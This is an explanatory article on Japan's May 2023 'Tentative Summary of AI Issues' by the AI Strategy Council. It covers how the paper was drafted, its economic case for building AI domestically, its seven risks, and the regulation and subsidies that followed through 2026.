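# Japan's "Tentative Summary of AI Issues" of May 2023

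## How the document was written in fifteen days

The "Tentative Summary of AI Issues" is a 17-page paper on generative AI, issued on 26 May 2023 by the eight outside experts on Japan's AI Strategy Council, also called the AI Strategic Council in official English texts. The full text is available only in Japanese (AI Strategic Council, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理*, 2023). Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound, and the experts were thinking mainly of two kinds: large language models, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and diffusion models, which make pictures. The Summary sets out what this technology could do for Japan, which risks it brought and what the government should do. A timeline of Japanese AI policy by the Washington think tank CSIS (2025) lists the Summary first among the measures that followed the arrival of generative AI, ahead of the business guidelines of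 April 2024 and the AI bill of February 2025.

### Spring 2023

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, spread rapidly from the end of November 2022. The Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* (2023) repeated the common claim that it had reached 100 million users faster than anything before it. People in Japan adopted it readily but also worried about privacy, copyright and false information.

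The governing Liberal Democratic Party had a programme ready by the middle of April, and some of what the Council's experts concluded in May was already circulating in the party. *The AI White Paper* (2023), by a party project team, asked for a new national AI strategy, stronger domestic development, thorough use of AI in government, encouragement for private users and a new approach to regulation. Its Japanese digest, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), quotes near the front two people who would sit on the Council a month later. Yutaka Matsuo expected effects on nearly all existing white-collar work, and Hiroaki Kitano compared what was happening to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. Kitano's comparison came up again at the Council's first meeting and, without the semiconductor, on the opening page of the Summary's main text.

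The civil service followed on 24 April. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread* relayed a Japanese newspaper report that the Cabinet Office was bringing several ministries together to deal with ChatGPT. The AI Strategy Team's first meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to its minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023). Hideki Murai, an adviser to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, led a group from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the communications, education and industry ministries, and the cybersecurity and privacy bodies. They discussed how civil servants could use ChatGPT within the security rules and heard an update on preparations for a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Japan held the G7 presidency that year, so Kishida's government needed something to tell other governments as well as its own offices.

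Kishida announced the expert panel on 9 May, at a discussion with six people in their thirties and forties who worked in or around AI. Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) quotes him as calling it a major question whether the government could keep up with the speed of the field. The panel met two days later.

### The eight members

Matsuo, an AI researcher and professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, was the chair. Two colleagues from the same university joined him: Yoshihiro Kawahara, also a professor of engineering, and Arisa Ema, who works on the ethics and governance of AI. Atsushi Okada is a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. Shinichi Yamaguchi, of the International University of Japan, studies disinformation. Kitano headed Sony's research company. Yohei Sadoshima ran Cork, which works with novelists and manga artists, and Kunihiro Tanaka ran Sakura Internet, which sells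 cloud computing.

The group was well informed but fairly narrow. Nobody came from a trade union, a consumer body or a school, although the Summary deals with jobs, personal data and homework. One of its main recommendations was public support for computing resources, the processors and data centres that AI models need. Tanaka had a commercial interest in this recommendation, though that doesn't make it wrong.

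### Forty minutes on 11 May

The officials framed the subject before the experts spoke. Murai presented their slides, the Cabinet Office's *AIを巡る主な論点* ("Main issues around AI"), which had three headings: use, concerns and risks, and development. Nearly every item under them was a question. Is Japan behind in using AI? How should it deal with false information, leaks of confidential data and threats to intellectual property? How should people think about responsibility for the use of AI? Is Japan behind in developing AI, and what should it strengthen?

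The evidence on the first question was thin, consisting of a 2018 Boston Consulting Group survey. There was better evidence on the last question, in a chart comparing models by their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The chart listed OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion and Google's PaLM at 540 billion, while models from the Japanese companies ABEJA and rinna had 13 billion and 1.3 billion. A Japanese-language version of HyperCLOVA, a model with Korean origins, came closer with 82 billion.

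The meeting ran from 9:30 to 10:10 at the Prime Minister's office, and the ministers' speeches were circulated in writing. The minutes, the AI Strategic Council's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), do not name the experts who spoke, but the remarks seem to follow the order of the membership list, and some speakers can be identified from what they said (one mentioned that he took his company public 18 years earlier). One member, evidently Okada, thought it was becoming unproductive to argue for or against hard law, meaning binding legislation rather than the guidelines and voluntary commitments known as soft law. He argued that a sensible statute could make business more predictable, but that no statute would settle everything. The next speaker preferred soft law wherever possible. He also wanted Japan to build a model at least as large as GPT-3, arguing that people who only observe a black box from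 outside are likely to write bad safety rules for it. Another warned that a state project planned and budgeted in the usual way would only start producing results a year or two later, when the situation would be completely different.

Versions of all three arguments are in the Summary, though without GPT-3 as the yardstick.

Kishida closed by instructing officials on the AI Strategy Team, under Murai, to work quickly across ministries on both the potential of AI and its risks. The Council would continue its discussions, and he wanted the results to inform the government's innovation strategy, its economic policy guidelines and international rule-making. Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023) reported that the guidelines were due in June. That deadline probably explains why the document was written in fifteen days.

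### The evening of 26 May

By 26 May the officials had written a full draft based on the members' opinions and had discussed it intensively with them. Murai presented it at 5 p.m. to seven of the eight members and three ministers: Sanae Takaichi for science policy, Taro Kono for digital affairs and Takeaki Matsumoto for communications. The education and industry ministries sent deputies. The meeting also had a short digest and a provisional English translation of the digest, although the text had not yet been agreed.

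The AI Strategic Council's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records comments that went well beyond drafting points. One member listed seven matters to weigh before any new regulation, including whether existing law already covers the problem, which AI counts as high-risk and how to enforce the rule. Another raised a faked picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which had moved share prices only days before. The Summary mentions this picture. A third said earlier AI guidelines covered systems that recognise or predict things, so they focused on fairness, privacy and human oversight. This member argued that personal dignity, the manipulation of feelings and people's dependence on machines matter much more with conversational AI. The final list of risks includes none of these three concerns.

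The meeting with ministers ended at six. From 18:20 to 20:20 the members, now including Kitano, went through the wording of the paper and the digest on their own, made changes and settled the final version.

Authorship is therefore mixed. Murai introduced both the issues paper and the draft, and parts of the Summary read like a ministry's progress report, such as the passage on workshops that the Digital Agency and the Cabinet's personnel bureau were planning for civil servants. Other parts don't read like ministry writing. The Summary opens with a visually impaired parent who can now keep up with notices from a child's school by using a start-up's summarising software, and a page later it lists the cartoon robots Doraemon and Astro Boy among the nation's intangible assets. Whoever wrote each paragraph, the experts had the last two hours to themselves and put their names to the result.

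### What is in it, and what the English digest leaves out

The finished text has three chapters. In the introduction, the members argue that Japan is well suited to generative AI and should act now. The second chapter sets out their basic principles, which are that Japan should lead on international rules, put up "guardrails" so that people can develop and use AI with confidence, and respond quickly with many parties involved. The third chapter, the longest, covers risks, use, development capability and other issues, including security and the organisation of government. The issues paper had put use first, but the members moved risks to the front because they saw risk policy as a large part of the government's job that both helps people in difficulty and gives developers room to work. The chapter lists seven risks. Unemployment is new since the issues paper, and the officials' question about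 responsibility for the use of AI has no entry of its own. A one-page annex covers debates in the United States, Britain, the EU, Italy, Germany, France and China, as well as the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

The official English version, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, is a digest of a few pages and a poor guide to the reasoning. It lists the seven risks only as headings, without the examples, applicable statutes or remedies. It omits the council's refusal to choose between hard and soft law, the argument that not using AI carries its own risks, the estimate of the digital deficit (Japan's trade shortfall in digital services), the demand that developers who take public support accept extra responsibility, and the whole annex. It also leaves out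 the members' admission that in so new a field nobody, expert or official, knew more than anyone else. These gaps were already in the Japanese original of the digest, the AI Strategic Council's *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*.

### An opinion that ministers adopted

The members describe the document, in a note at the front of the full text, as their view as experts at the end of May 2023. They hope it will be useful to officials and help wider debate. It is not a cabinet decision and puts no duty on anyone. The OECD's entry *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* (2025), which Japan's contact point supplied, classes it among reports and white papers and marks it "Non-binding".

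The AI Strategic Council also left two existing policies in place. "AI Strategy 2022" was the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy and using it against imminent crises. The 2019 "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" rest on human dignity, diversity and sustainability, and contain seven principles on matters such as privacy, security and fair competition. The Council addressed only what generative AI had changed. Anyone could now make text, pictures and voices good enough to deceive people, and use was growing very rapidly around the world.

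The paper was "tentative" mostly because of when it was written. The members expected technical progress to continue for a long time and to raise issues they had not thought of. They also wrote that the government should consult the public and businesses when it turned the paper into policy, since fifteen days had left little time for consultation. Ministers did not treat the content as provisional. On the afternoon of 26 May, while the wording was still open, Takaichi promised to put the content firmly into the government's policy documents once it reflected the members' comments. Matsumoto noted that the paper had "tentative" in its title but still thanked the members for it, because he needed it for the G7 talks.

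The follow-up took two weeks. On 29 May officials discussed their next steps, according to the AI Strategy Team's *第5回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023). By 1 June The Japan News' *Japan to promote use of generative AI while addressing risks* (2023) was describing a draft innovation strategy with a similar mixture of promotion and caution. On 8 June a council of ministers approved the Summary as an agenda item together with that draft. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *第１６回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2023) shows that the ministers did this by circulating papers, so there was little or no discussion. The cabinet adopted the innovation strategy on 9 June. Its decision does not cover the Summary, but the strategy's AI section is largely a shorter version of the Summary.

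In that section the Cabinet Office names the Summary and adopts its guardrails, its division of duties among developers, service providers and users, and its idea of using new technology to counter the problems new technology creates. The section also includes the Summary's development programme: more computing resources and data, energy-saving chips, and better use of renewable and other electricity, partly by using data centres in the regions. The experts had wanted the government to look at third-party certification and audits for AI, and to consider pressing the main developers directly for transparency, but the strategy's AI section omits both of these more demanding proposals. It doesn't mention unemployment either. It restores a worry from the issues paper of 11 May that competition over scale would let a few very large systems dominate.

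The economic policy guidelines contain far less about the Summary. The Cabinet Office's draft of 7 June, *経済財政運営と改革の基本方針 2023（仮称）（原案）* (2023), names it in a short paragraph at the end of a passage on digitalisation. Two sentences there state that Japan will lead the international discussion, deal with the risks, make the best use of AI, and expand computing resources and data. The guidelines were on the agenda of a half-hour joint meeting on 16 June, and the attendance list in the Council of New Form of Capitalism Realization's *第 20 回新しい資本主義実現会議 議事要旨* (2023) includes Kishida and Matsuo.

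## The economic case for using and building AI in Japan

The Tentative Summary begins its economic argument by comparing AI with the combustion engine and the internet. Japan adopted the combustion engine quickly, improved it and built a car industry that came to lead the world. With the internet, Japan was slower to form a strategy and make decisions, invested less and fell behind. The members of the AI Strategic Council thought Japan was well placed to compete in AI, and they expected AI to bring a bigger change than either earlier technology. Cars had given people freedom of movement and smartphones had given them freedom of information. AI seemed likely to bring some new freedom, though nobody could yet say what kind.

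The combustion engine and the internet are only two cases to draw a lesson from, and the first fits badly. The combustion engine was invented in the nineteenth century, but Japan only became the world's largest car producer in 1980. Its success could just as well show that a country can start late and then manufacture better than its rivals, which is no argument for hurrying. The internet example supports the members' programme more directly, since they go on to ask for speed and money.

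The members also thought that open development of the technology let anyone enter the field, wherever they were and however much capital they had. But they wrote that the supply of computing resources fell far short of domestic demand. Both statements can be true if the first is about building services on existing models and the second is about training new ones. The members didn't draw that distinction, but much of their case depends on it, because a country can be good at using AI without building any.

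### Five reasons why AI should suit Japan

The members list several "affinities" between generative AI and Japan. One is the level of Japanese research, which they call extremely high, and they say that no country outside the United States and China is far ahead. They give no measure to support either claim. At the AI Strategic Council's first meeting, one member had said that Japanese research and development was behind, and another that Japan had little presence at the international conferences where the newest results are presented. The government has since adopted the more pessimistic view. Its outline of the AI Promotion Act, the 2025 law on AI research and use, starts from the premise that Japan lags in both developing and using AI (reproduced in Cabinet Office, *ＡＩ政策の現状*, 2026).

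The members believed that Doraemon and Astro Boy had given the public a shared picture of machines living happily alongside people. They may be right, but people in Japan used generative AI much less than people in the United States or China. In the communications ministry's surveys, which the Cabinet Office cites, 9.1% of individuals in Japan were using generative AI in 2023, against 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. A year later, 26.7% had some experience of it, against 68.8% and 81.2%. The two surveys describe use differently, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Japanese non-users mostly said that they had no need for it or didn't know how to use it.

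The claim about care and creativity is a national stereotype. The members partly acknowledge this by attributing to unnamed others the view that writing good inputs for an AI suits Japanese people. One member, evidently the manga editor Sadoshima, had been less confident on 11 May. He said AI was already cutting creators' working hours, but everyone could use the same tools, so creators elsewhere might overtake the Japanese.

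There is real evidence that Japan's workforce is shrinking, though this shows a need for AI rather than an aptitude for it. The Cabinet Office puts the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo at about a fifth, or 15 million people, in 30 years. It also cites an estimate by Mizuho, a financial group, that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save 17.2% of working hours. So far, the industries with the worst labour shortages use AI least. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) gives figures from a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers. In information and communications, 46.8% said that their employer had introduced generative AI, was testing it or let staff use it. The share was 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in transport and 8.9% in health and care.

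Finally, the members argued that large industries such as manufacturing, finance and medicine had made poor use of digital technology and might now catch up in one leap. Demand for AI from these industries is plausible, but the members assert that they might catch up this way without supporting the claim. In their chapter on use, they write that AI depends on organisations first linking up their data, which poorly digitalised organisations tend not to have done.

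### The rubbish-sorting assistant in Mitoyo

The members preferred to illustrate the future with small examples rather than forecasts. The visually impaired parent in the opening passage and the start-up that summarised the school notices are both unnamed, so a reader can't follow their story any further, though the other example has a traceable history.

The members report that Mitoyo, a city of about 59,000 people in Kagawa prefecture, had worked with a university laboratory to develop an AI assistant that could explain the city's rubbish-sorting rules in many languages. Residents sort their rubbish into 18 categories, and more than a thousand of them are foreign nationals. The members saw the start of a cycle in which small conveniences attract users, the users' comments lead to improvements, and better AI eventually raises national productivity. They don't mention that the laboratory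 was Matsuo's own, or that the public trial would only start on 1 June, six days after they finished writing.

Sumida Ward Assembly's *行政調査報告書* (2023) records what the city's officials told councillors from Sumida, a ward of Tokyo, who visited in October 2023. The city had planned a trial of about six months but stopped it on 7 July. About 60% of the assistant's answers were correct at the start, and a month of corrections made little difference. Officials had also forgotten to tell residents not to act on the answers, so staff stayed until around midnight publishing lists of errors.

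The city and the laboratory then went through the roughly 3,000 questions they had collected, and by October accuracy was close to 90%. The city wanted nearly 100%, because a wrong answer could leave a bag uncollected with a yellow card on it, which made work for the resident, the contractor and the city. The official in charge expected a full launch to add to his staff's workload, and he doubted that the city hall had many jobs for which 90% accuracy would be enough. He still hoped for a second trial, and thought the research could be useful elsewhere even if the city stopped using it for rubbish.

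The members' cycle therefore had trouble at its first step, because more users meant more mistakes for officials to correct. Mitoyo used the models of 2023, so it is poor evidence of what AI can do now. But the job still isn't trivial. In July 2026 Miyoshi, a different city, in Hiroshima prefecture, tried a telephone assistant for rubbish questions. Miyoshi City's *ごみ分別案内 Voice AI 実証実験結果報告書* (2026) reports that 71.5% of answers were correct in a sample of 191 calls, with misheard names of items and districts among the main problems. The assistant handled 41.4% of those calls without passing them to staff.

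### One system or many

The members left open whether one large general-purpose system would dominate the market or separate systems for medicine, law and other fields would survive. On 26 May, one member called specialised models an opportunity for Japan but wondered in the same remarks whether they would be viable.

In July 2026 the government chose 19 fields, including drug development and police operations, for intensive support in developing specialised AI, which it calls "vertical AI", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026). Yet the Cabinet Office explains that developers make these systems by taking a general model and either training it further on an industry's data or giving it documents to look things up in. One example is a corporate lending system by the bank MUFG and the start-up Sakana AI that drafts loan proposals and runs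 financial simulations. If specialised products are built on general models, both can thrive, and the more important question for Japan is who owns the general models.

### The risk of not using AI

This question of ownership also arises in what the members call the risk of not using AI, which covers several dangers. If Japan took no part in developing AI, it would struggle to understand the technical risks and would lose access to the latest knowledge. If Japanese developers and service providers were uncompetitive, foreign suppliers could cut the country off, and the digital deficit, "said to be" 4 trillion yen, would grow. If companies and individuals didn't use AI, Japan's productivity would lag behind that of other countries.

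The Summary gives no year, source or definition for its figure of 4 trillion yen. On 11 May a member, evidently Tanaka, had put the deficit in all information-related trade at 4.7 trillion yen and predicted a deficit of nearly 10 trillion yen for cloud services alone by 2030. At the AI Strategic Council's second meeting, a speaker, apparently the same member, gave a figure of about 3 trillion yen for IT services and forecast about 8 trillion yen for 2030 in connection with the government's own cloud. These figures cover different services, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Summary's figure falls between the estimates of 3 and 4.7 trillion yen, and it supports little more than the claim that the deficit is large and probably growing.

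Dependence on foreign suppliers is a better argument for building AI in Japan than the trade deficit. A supplier can raise its prices or withdraw, and a country without its own engineers has no fallback. A trade deficit isn't a loss. Tanaka complained that Japan gets poorer the more it digitalises, and gave the example of the 20 dollars a month that his company was sending abroad for ChatGPT, but the company presumably got something worth more than that in return.

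If Japanese firms adopt foreign AI as fast as possible, productivity should rise, but the deficit will also grow. The members want higher productivity without a larger deficit, which is possible only if Japan builds some of the AI it uses, so most of their economic programme is about building AI.

### What the members asked the government to pay for

The "Tentative Summary of AI Issues" proposed that the state supply computing resources and data but leave the models to private developers, so that officials wouldn't become a bottleneck. It expected electricity to be the next shortage after processors, so it also proposed energy measures, which the innovation strategy adopted in June. Public bodies should open their data to Japanese companies and universities, with due regard to copyright, and national research institutes should lead the effort to assemble Japanese-language data. Support should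 follow the market and move quickly. Developers would first catch up with the state of the art, then refine their own techniques and train people, and only later compete abroad. Those who took public money would be expected to do more than other developers to be transparent, ensure reliability and explain risks. The chapter contains no budget, target or deadline.

The AI Strategic Council's *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of its fourth meeting, shows that by 4 August, within weeks of the Tentative Summary, the economy ministry had decided to subsidise private companies adding computing capacity. It had also chosen one developer, Preferred Networks, to have exclusive use of part of the state's ABCI supercomputer for about two months. Members said this was far too little, and one thought the country was short by orders of magnitude. Developers need more capacity because training runs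 fail and have to be repeated, and researchers whom companies try to recruit from abroad ask how many GPUs they will get. Another member warned against wasting subsidies on products with a little AI added.

The main scheme, GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), followed in February 2024. Tsuruoka (2025) describes it from inside the economy ministry in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*. The first round ran for six months and gave smaller companies a fixed-sum grant and large ones half their costs. It covered only fees for Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. This was probably a quick way to get processors, but the money went to two American suppliers under a policy meant to reduce foreign dependence. In the second and third rounds, which ran between October 2024 and February 2026, smaller companies received two-thirds of their costs and could use any computing provider. The ministry also began to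 pay for preparing data.

More than 300 people gained experience of building models in the first round, a fair result for a scheme meant to train developers. In the Summary, the members had wanted national institutes to concentrate on Japanese text, but GENIAC's data projects backed companies and an industry association collecting call-centre speech, shop and building-site video, medical images and robot movements. The ministry added about 780 million yen in prizes for applications and safety techniques. On the extra duties for subsidised developers, Tsuruoka mentions that the first round emphasised publishing know-how. That helps other developers, but it isn't the same as explaining a model's risks to the public.

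### The deficit, adoption and investment by 2026

The digital deficit reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, according to Tsuruoka. That is two-thirds above the members' figure, though the definitions may differ. The members were right that the deficit would grow. GENIAC was only months old and could hardly have changed the total, much of which comes from cloud computing, video streaming and online advertising.

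Adoption has grown but from a low base. The share of Japanese companies using generative AI at work rose from 46.8% in 2023 to 55.2% in 2024, when the American, Chinese and German shares were all above 90%. Japan compares better in a Microsoft measure for early 2026, also cited by the Cabinet Office. It puts use at 22.5% of Japan's population, 48th in the world, against 31.3% in the United States and 16.4% in China, with Japan growing third-fastest. A ministry survey puts China at 81%, so the two sources are clearly counting different things and the Microsoft figure can't be used to extend the ministry's series. The Cabinet Office attributes the wider range of uses to AI's much better performance in Japanese. This supports what the members said about the language, even if the models are foreign.

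The sums have become much larger. Dataconomy's *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (2025) reported a five-year programme for domestic models, starting in fiscal 2026. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which treats computing resources, data and a stable electricity supply as national foundations. Fear of supply cut-offs has led to a policy of "AI sovereignty", which MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) describes as avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries.

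Takaichi, who as science minister had promised in 2023 to put the Council's work into policy, was now prime minister. Four days before the cabinet decision, she announced concentrated public and private investment in vertical AI and in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. In her speech, in the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), she named a special investment frame for this but gave no amount in yen. The research firm IDC Japan expects annual data-centre investment to triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029.

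The government has not yet decided how to judge the plan's results. 日本時事新聞 reported that in October 2026 officials were still asking their expert panel whether the amount of public and private investment should be one of the indicators. A working group that includes Matsuo has until March 2027 to choose the indicators.

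## The seven risks and the rule of using existing law first

The economic programme depended on people and companies being willing to use AI, and the Tentative Summary proposed "guardrails" to reassure them. A guardrail protects drivers without slowing them down, so the term suits a policy of promoting AI. It fits less well with uses that a government might want to ban outright, as the European Union was then proposing to do with some kinds of AI.

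### Four steps

The members' rule for handling a risk amounts to a procedure:

1. Developers, service providers and users assess their own risks and manage them, both by following existing laws and guidelines and by technical means.
2. If a risk is already appearing and existing law can deal with it, the government acts at once, for instance by making sure that people know the law.
3. If existing law may fall short, the government studies what to do, with an eye to other countries.
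4. For risks that may come later, the government keeps watch with the help of experts and joins international discussions.

There is a good case for starting with existing law. A man who clones a voice to swindle a pensioner has committed fraud whatever software he used, so the police can act without an AI statute. In May 2024 Japanese police arrested a young person with no IT background on suspicion of making ransomware with generative AI. An expert mentioned the arrest at a government meeting that August, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

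The rule is weakest at the move from step 2 to step 3. The "Tentative Summary of AI Issues" doesn't say who decides whether existing law has failed, what test they should use, or when they must decide, so a government could stay at step 2 for years without breaking the rule.

The Tentative Summary also does not choose between hard and soft law. It says any new rule should not be excessive, should help companies predict what they may do, and should leave room for change. Detailed statutes tend to be more predictable and guidelines more flexible, so the paper in effect leaves the choice to be made risk by risk.

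Another principle in the Tentative Summary was to answer new technology with new technology. The precedents were browser filters for harmful content, spam filters for email and driver assistance in cars. For AI, the members hoped for software that deletes unsuitable output and systems that rate content by its source. These precedents are fair, but laws against email fraud were still needed after spam filters were introduced.

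All this relies on companies being open. The members wanted developers to disclose what data their models learn from, how they prepare it and how the models produce answers, so that users could choose a suitable system and trace faults. But in the passage on personal data, they conceded that checking whether a company follows the rules may be difficult, which is a serious problem because the procedure starts with self-assessment.

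### The seven risks

| Risk | Example the members gave | Remedy they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and misuse of personal data | A chatbot provider infers users' tastes from their conversations and sells advertising on that basis | Companies disclose how they handle data; the government considers how to treat data in such advanced technology |
| Crime | Cloned voices in telephone scams; instructions for making weapons or drugs | Laws on fraud, unauthorised access, weapons and drugs; software that suppresses dangerous answers |
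| Disinformation | Fake pictures, and fake accounts that manipulate opinion | Penal Code; tools that detect AI-made content |
| Cyberattacks | Attack emails that security tools miss; attacks on AI systems themselves | The government collects and publicises cases; defenders use AI too |
| Schools | Homework done by AI; weaker creativity | Ministry guidelines before the summer; lessons in using AI |
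| Copyright | Output that resembles existing works; more disputes than creators can handle | The government explains current law; experts study the open questions |
| Unemployment | Job losses in writing, image-making and the professions | Research on employment; retraining and help with changing jobs |

The meaning of "existing law" varies by risk. The "Tentative Summary of AI Issues" cites particular articles only for crime and disinformation. For unemployment, it names no statute and proposes gathering information as the immediate remedy.

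### The fake explosion near the Pentagon

The disinformation entry best shows how the rule applies, and the fake Pentagon picture is a good test case. It had moved share prices and led a major Indian television channel to report the explosion as real, as one member, evidently Yamaguchi, told the AI Strategic Council on 26 May. In Japan, someone had already posted false pictures made with AI during the 2022 floods in Shizuoka.

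For the time being, the members expected the Penal Code to deal with such cases. Article 230 covers defamation, Article 233 covers damaging someone's credit and obstructing business by deception, and Article 234 covers obstructing business by force. A fake picture of an explosion defames nobody in particular, so a prosecutor would probably have to use Article 233 and show that the picture had obstructed somebody's work, perhaps that of the police or the fire brigade. These offences don't easily cover the harm to an investor who sold shares in a panic, and even a successful prosecution would come long after the market had moved. Nor do they easily cover a voter who believes a false story, although the members named elections among the things at risk.

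Technical remedies are at least faster. The members wanted the government to encourage software that recognises AI-made content and systems that stop deepfakes from circulating. At the AI Strategic Council's first meeting a member, evidently Yamaguchi again, had described a service where anyone could upload a picture and learn how likely it was to be AI-made. Such a service might have helped with the Pentagon picture, but it can't show whether a picture is misleading. A newspaper can illustrate an accurate article with an AI image, and an old photograph of a real fire can deceive people as well as a fake one. Rating content by its source addresses deception more directly.

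Takaichi, then science minister, preferred quick official corrections. She had heard that officials, companies and experts in Taiwan corrected false reports within two hours. In June she warned that fakes during a disaster could delay evacuation and rescue, and asked for a Japanese system to correct them, according to the AI Strategic Council's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

In 2024 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law requiring large online platforms to handle removals faster and be open about how they do it. Matsumoto, the communications minister, expected it to work against AI-made falsehoods too. The law is an example of the procedure's third step. It puts new duties on the platforms that spread falsehoods, and the three Penal Code articles hardly apply to those platforms.

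### What the list leaves out

The Tentative Summary covers bias in one sentence, at the end of the disinformation entry. The members noted that unfairness over gender, race and region was attracting attention abroad and needed watching. They expressly gave no examples, though their own annex mentions a joint statement by four American agencies that AI could produce unlawful bias and discrimination. By August 2024, experts advising the government were worried about AI that screens students applying for jobs. One of them argued that inaccurate and opaque judgments of people raise problems that the data protection law doesn't cover.

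The members suggested leaving military and security uses to specialist departments where secrecy required it. That is reasonable for a panel with no security expert, but as a result the public document contains almost nothing on the subject.

The annex shows how unsettled other governments were that spring. Italy's data protection authority had suspended ChatGPT and then lifted the order, which the country's deputy prime minister had called excessive. A committee of the European Parliament had just voted to tighten the EU's AI bill, and China was consulting on a rule requiring officials to review services before release. The last row covers the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, with developers proceeding only once they were confident of managing the risks. The members recorded that well-known AI researchers had signed it, but didn't discuss its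 argument in the main text.

The main text omits loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop it. The members did ask for research on ways to control generative AI, but only to prevent people from using it to commit fraud or make weapons. The main text also omits legal liability, which was a question in the AI Strategic Council's issues paper, and emotional dependence on machines, which a member had raised on 26 May. The members did write that the government must be able to respond to unforeseen events, which covers all three topics but doesn't assign anyone a task.

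By September 2025, the list of risks in Shoji Watanabe's slides *AIの現状と課題* (2025), which draw on Cabinet Office material, included both dependence and loss of control.

### Disagreements over regulation and labels

The members agreed to try existing law first but disagreed on how much to regulate after that. On 26 May one member, apparently Yamaguchi judging by the order of speakers, opposed starting with strong regulation because he thought it would hinder legitimate activity, fail to stop people from using AI and push the problems somewhere harder to see. The lawyer Okada had been more open to statutes. Another member reported on 11 May that some people at a recent World Economic Forum meeting wanted developers to obtain approval similar to that required for new medicines, but no member took up the idea.

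They also differed over labels. Yamaguchi wanted platforms to develop detection tools and label content. Okada evidently doubted that a legal duty to mark things "made with AI" would work, because breaches are hard to detect, the duty might drive offenders underground, and human and AI work may eventually mix too thoroughly to separate. The two views are compatible, since a platform can label what it detects without a law that binds every author. The final text encourages detection software and contains no duty to label. Matsuo later raised the subject again in a list of future topics, the AI Strategic Council's *AI 戦略会議の今後の課題（案）*, which refers to the European debate on compulsory disclosure.

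On transparency, Okada thought publishing whole algorithms was unrealistic because of trade secrets and the risk of abuse. He pointed to a Japanese law that makes selected online platforms disclose the main factors behind their rankings, but he wasn't sure a similar list would reveal much about an AI model.

### Creators and copyright

Creators were already protesting when the members met again on 26 June 2023. One member, evidently the manga editor Sadoshima, complained that the creators were failing to distinguish between training a model on existing works, generating an image and using that image. Online critics were persistently accusing artists who used AI of plagiarism. The next speaker had also seen people who had made money with AI taunt the artists whose work came first. He said copyright rests on respect for the original creator, but warned against scaring users off by suddenly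 accusing them of breaking the law.

Separating the three stages is a good reply to the claim that every AI picture infringes copyright, but it doesn't address artists' objections to the training itself. The members had accepted in May that training on copyrighted works might sometimes harm rights holders unfairly, and left experts to work out when.

The government responded mostly by explaining the law. About 9,000 people watched an online seminar on AI and copyright on 19 June 2023. In March 2024 a subcommittee at the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave its interpretation of how current law applies to training and output, and in May a Cabinet Office study group recommended combining law, technology and contracts. The AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report（Tentative）*, on which the government based its later AI law, describes both the interpretation and the recommendation.

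This hasn't satisfied every critic. On 18 August 2026 an expert panel approved draft transparency principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI, with no legal force and no penalties. The Communist Party's newspaper, in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), called the regulation toothless and complained that it left rights holders behind. The official reply to such complaints, in the study group's report, is that guidelines can follow technology quickly and do less harm to innovation. The report also concedes that guidelines may depend on companies' goodwill.

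### Guidelines for schools and businesses

The education ministry quickly drafted guidelines in June 2023. Pupils would learn what generative AI is before using it, and teachers would judge each use by whether it serves the lesson. A few schools would try generative AI first, while all schools would teach habits such as checking facts. Pupils would learn that submitting AI output as their own work for a competition or a report could be improper. One member wanted the guidelines to cover human dignity too, because pupils could use AI images to bully each other. The ministry published the guidelines that July, and a year later it had a group working on a revision.

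Takaichi had proposed merging the communications and industry ministries' separate guidelines for companies. The result was the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, which has sections for developers, providers and business users. It covers fairness, safety and accountability, filling some of the gaps in the May 2023 list, and adds the G7's principles for the most advanced systems. Companies follow the guidelines voluntarily.

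At the August 2024 meeting, one expert said that when he presented the guidelines to foreign companies, they turned their attention elsewhere once he explained that there was no penalty. He said the major companies did comply, but he thought Japan might need legal powers to obtain information. In a survey the study group cites, only 13% of respondents in Japan thought they could use AI safely under current rules, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

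Officials are now revising the guidelines' list of risks. A working group met three times between August and October 2026, but the officials' papers for all three remain secret, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026).

### A law without penalties

The study group kept the 2023 rule and made it more precise by saying that legal regulation should apply only where the government can't expect companies to act voluntarily. This roughly supplies the test that the third step lacked. The group did want a statute letting the government ask companies in Japan and abroad for information, because officials can't judge a risk they know nothing about.

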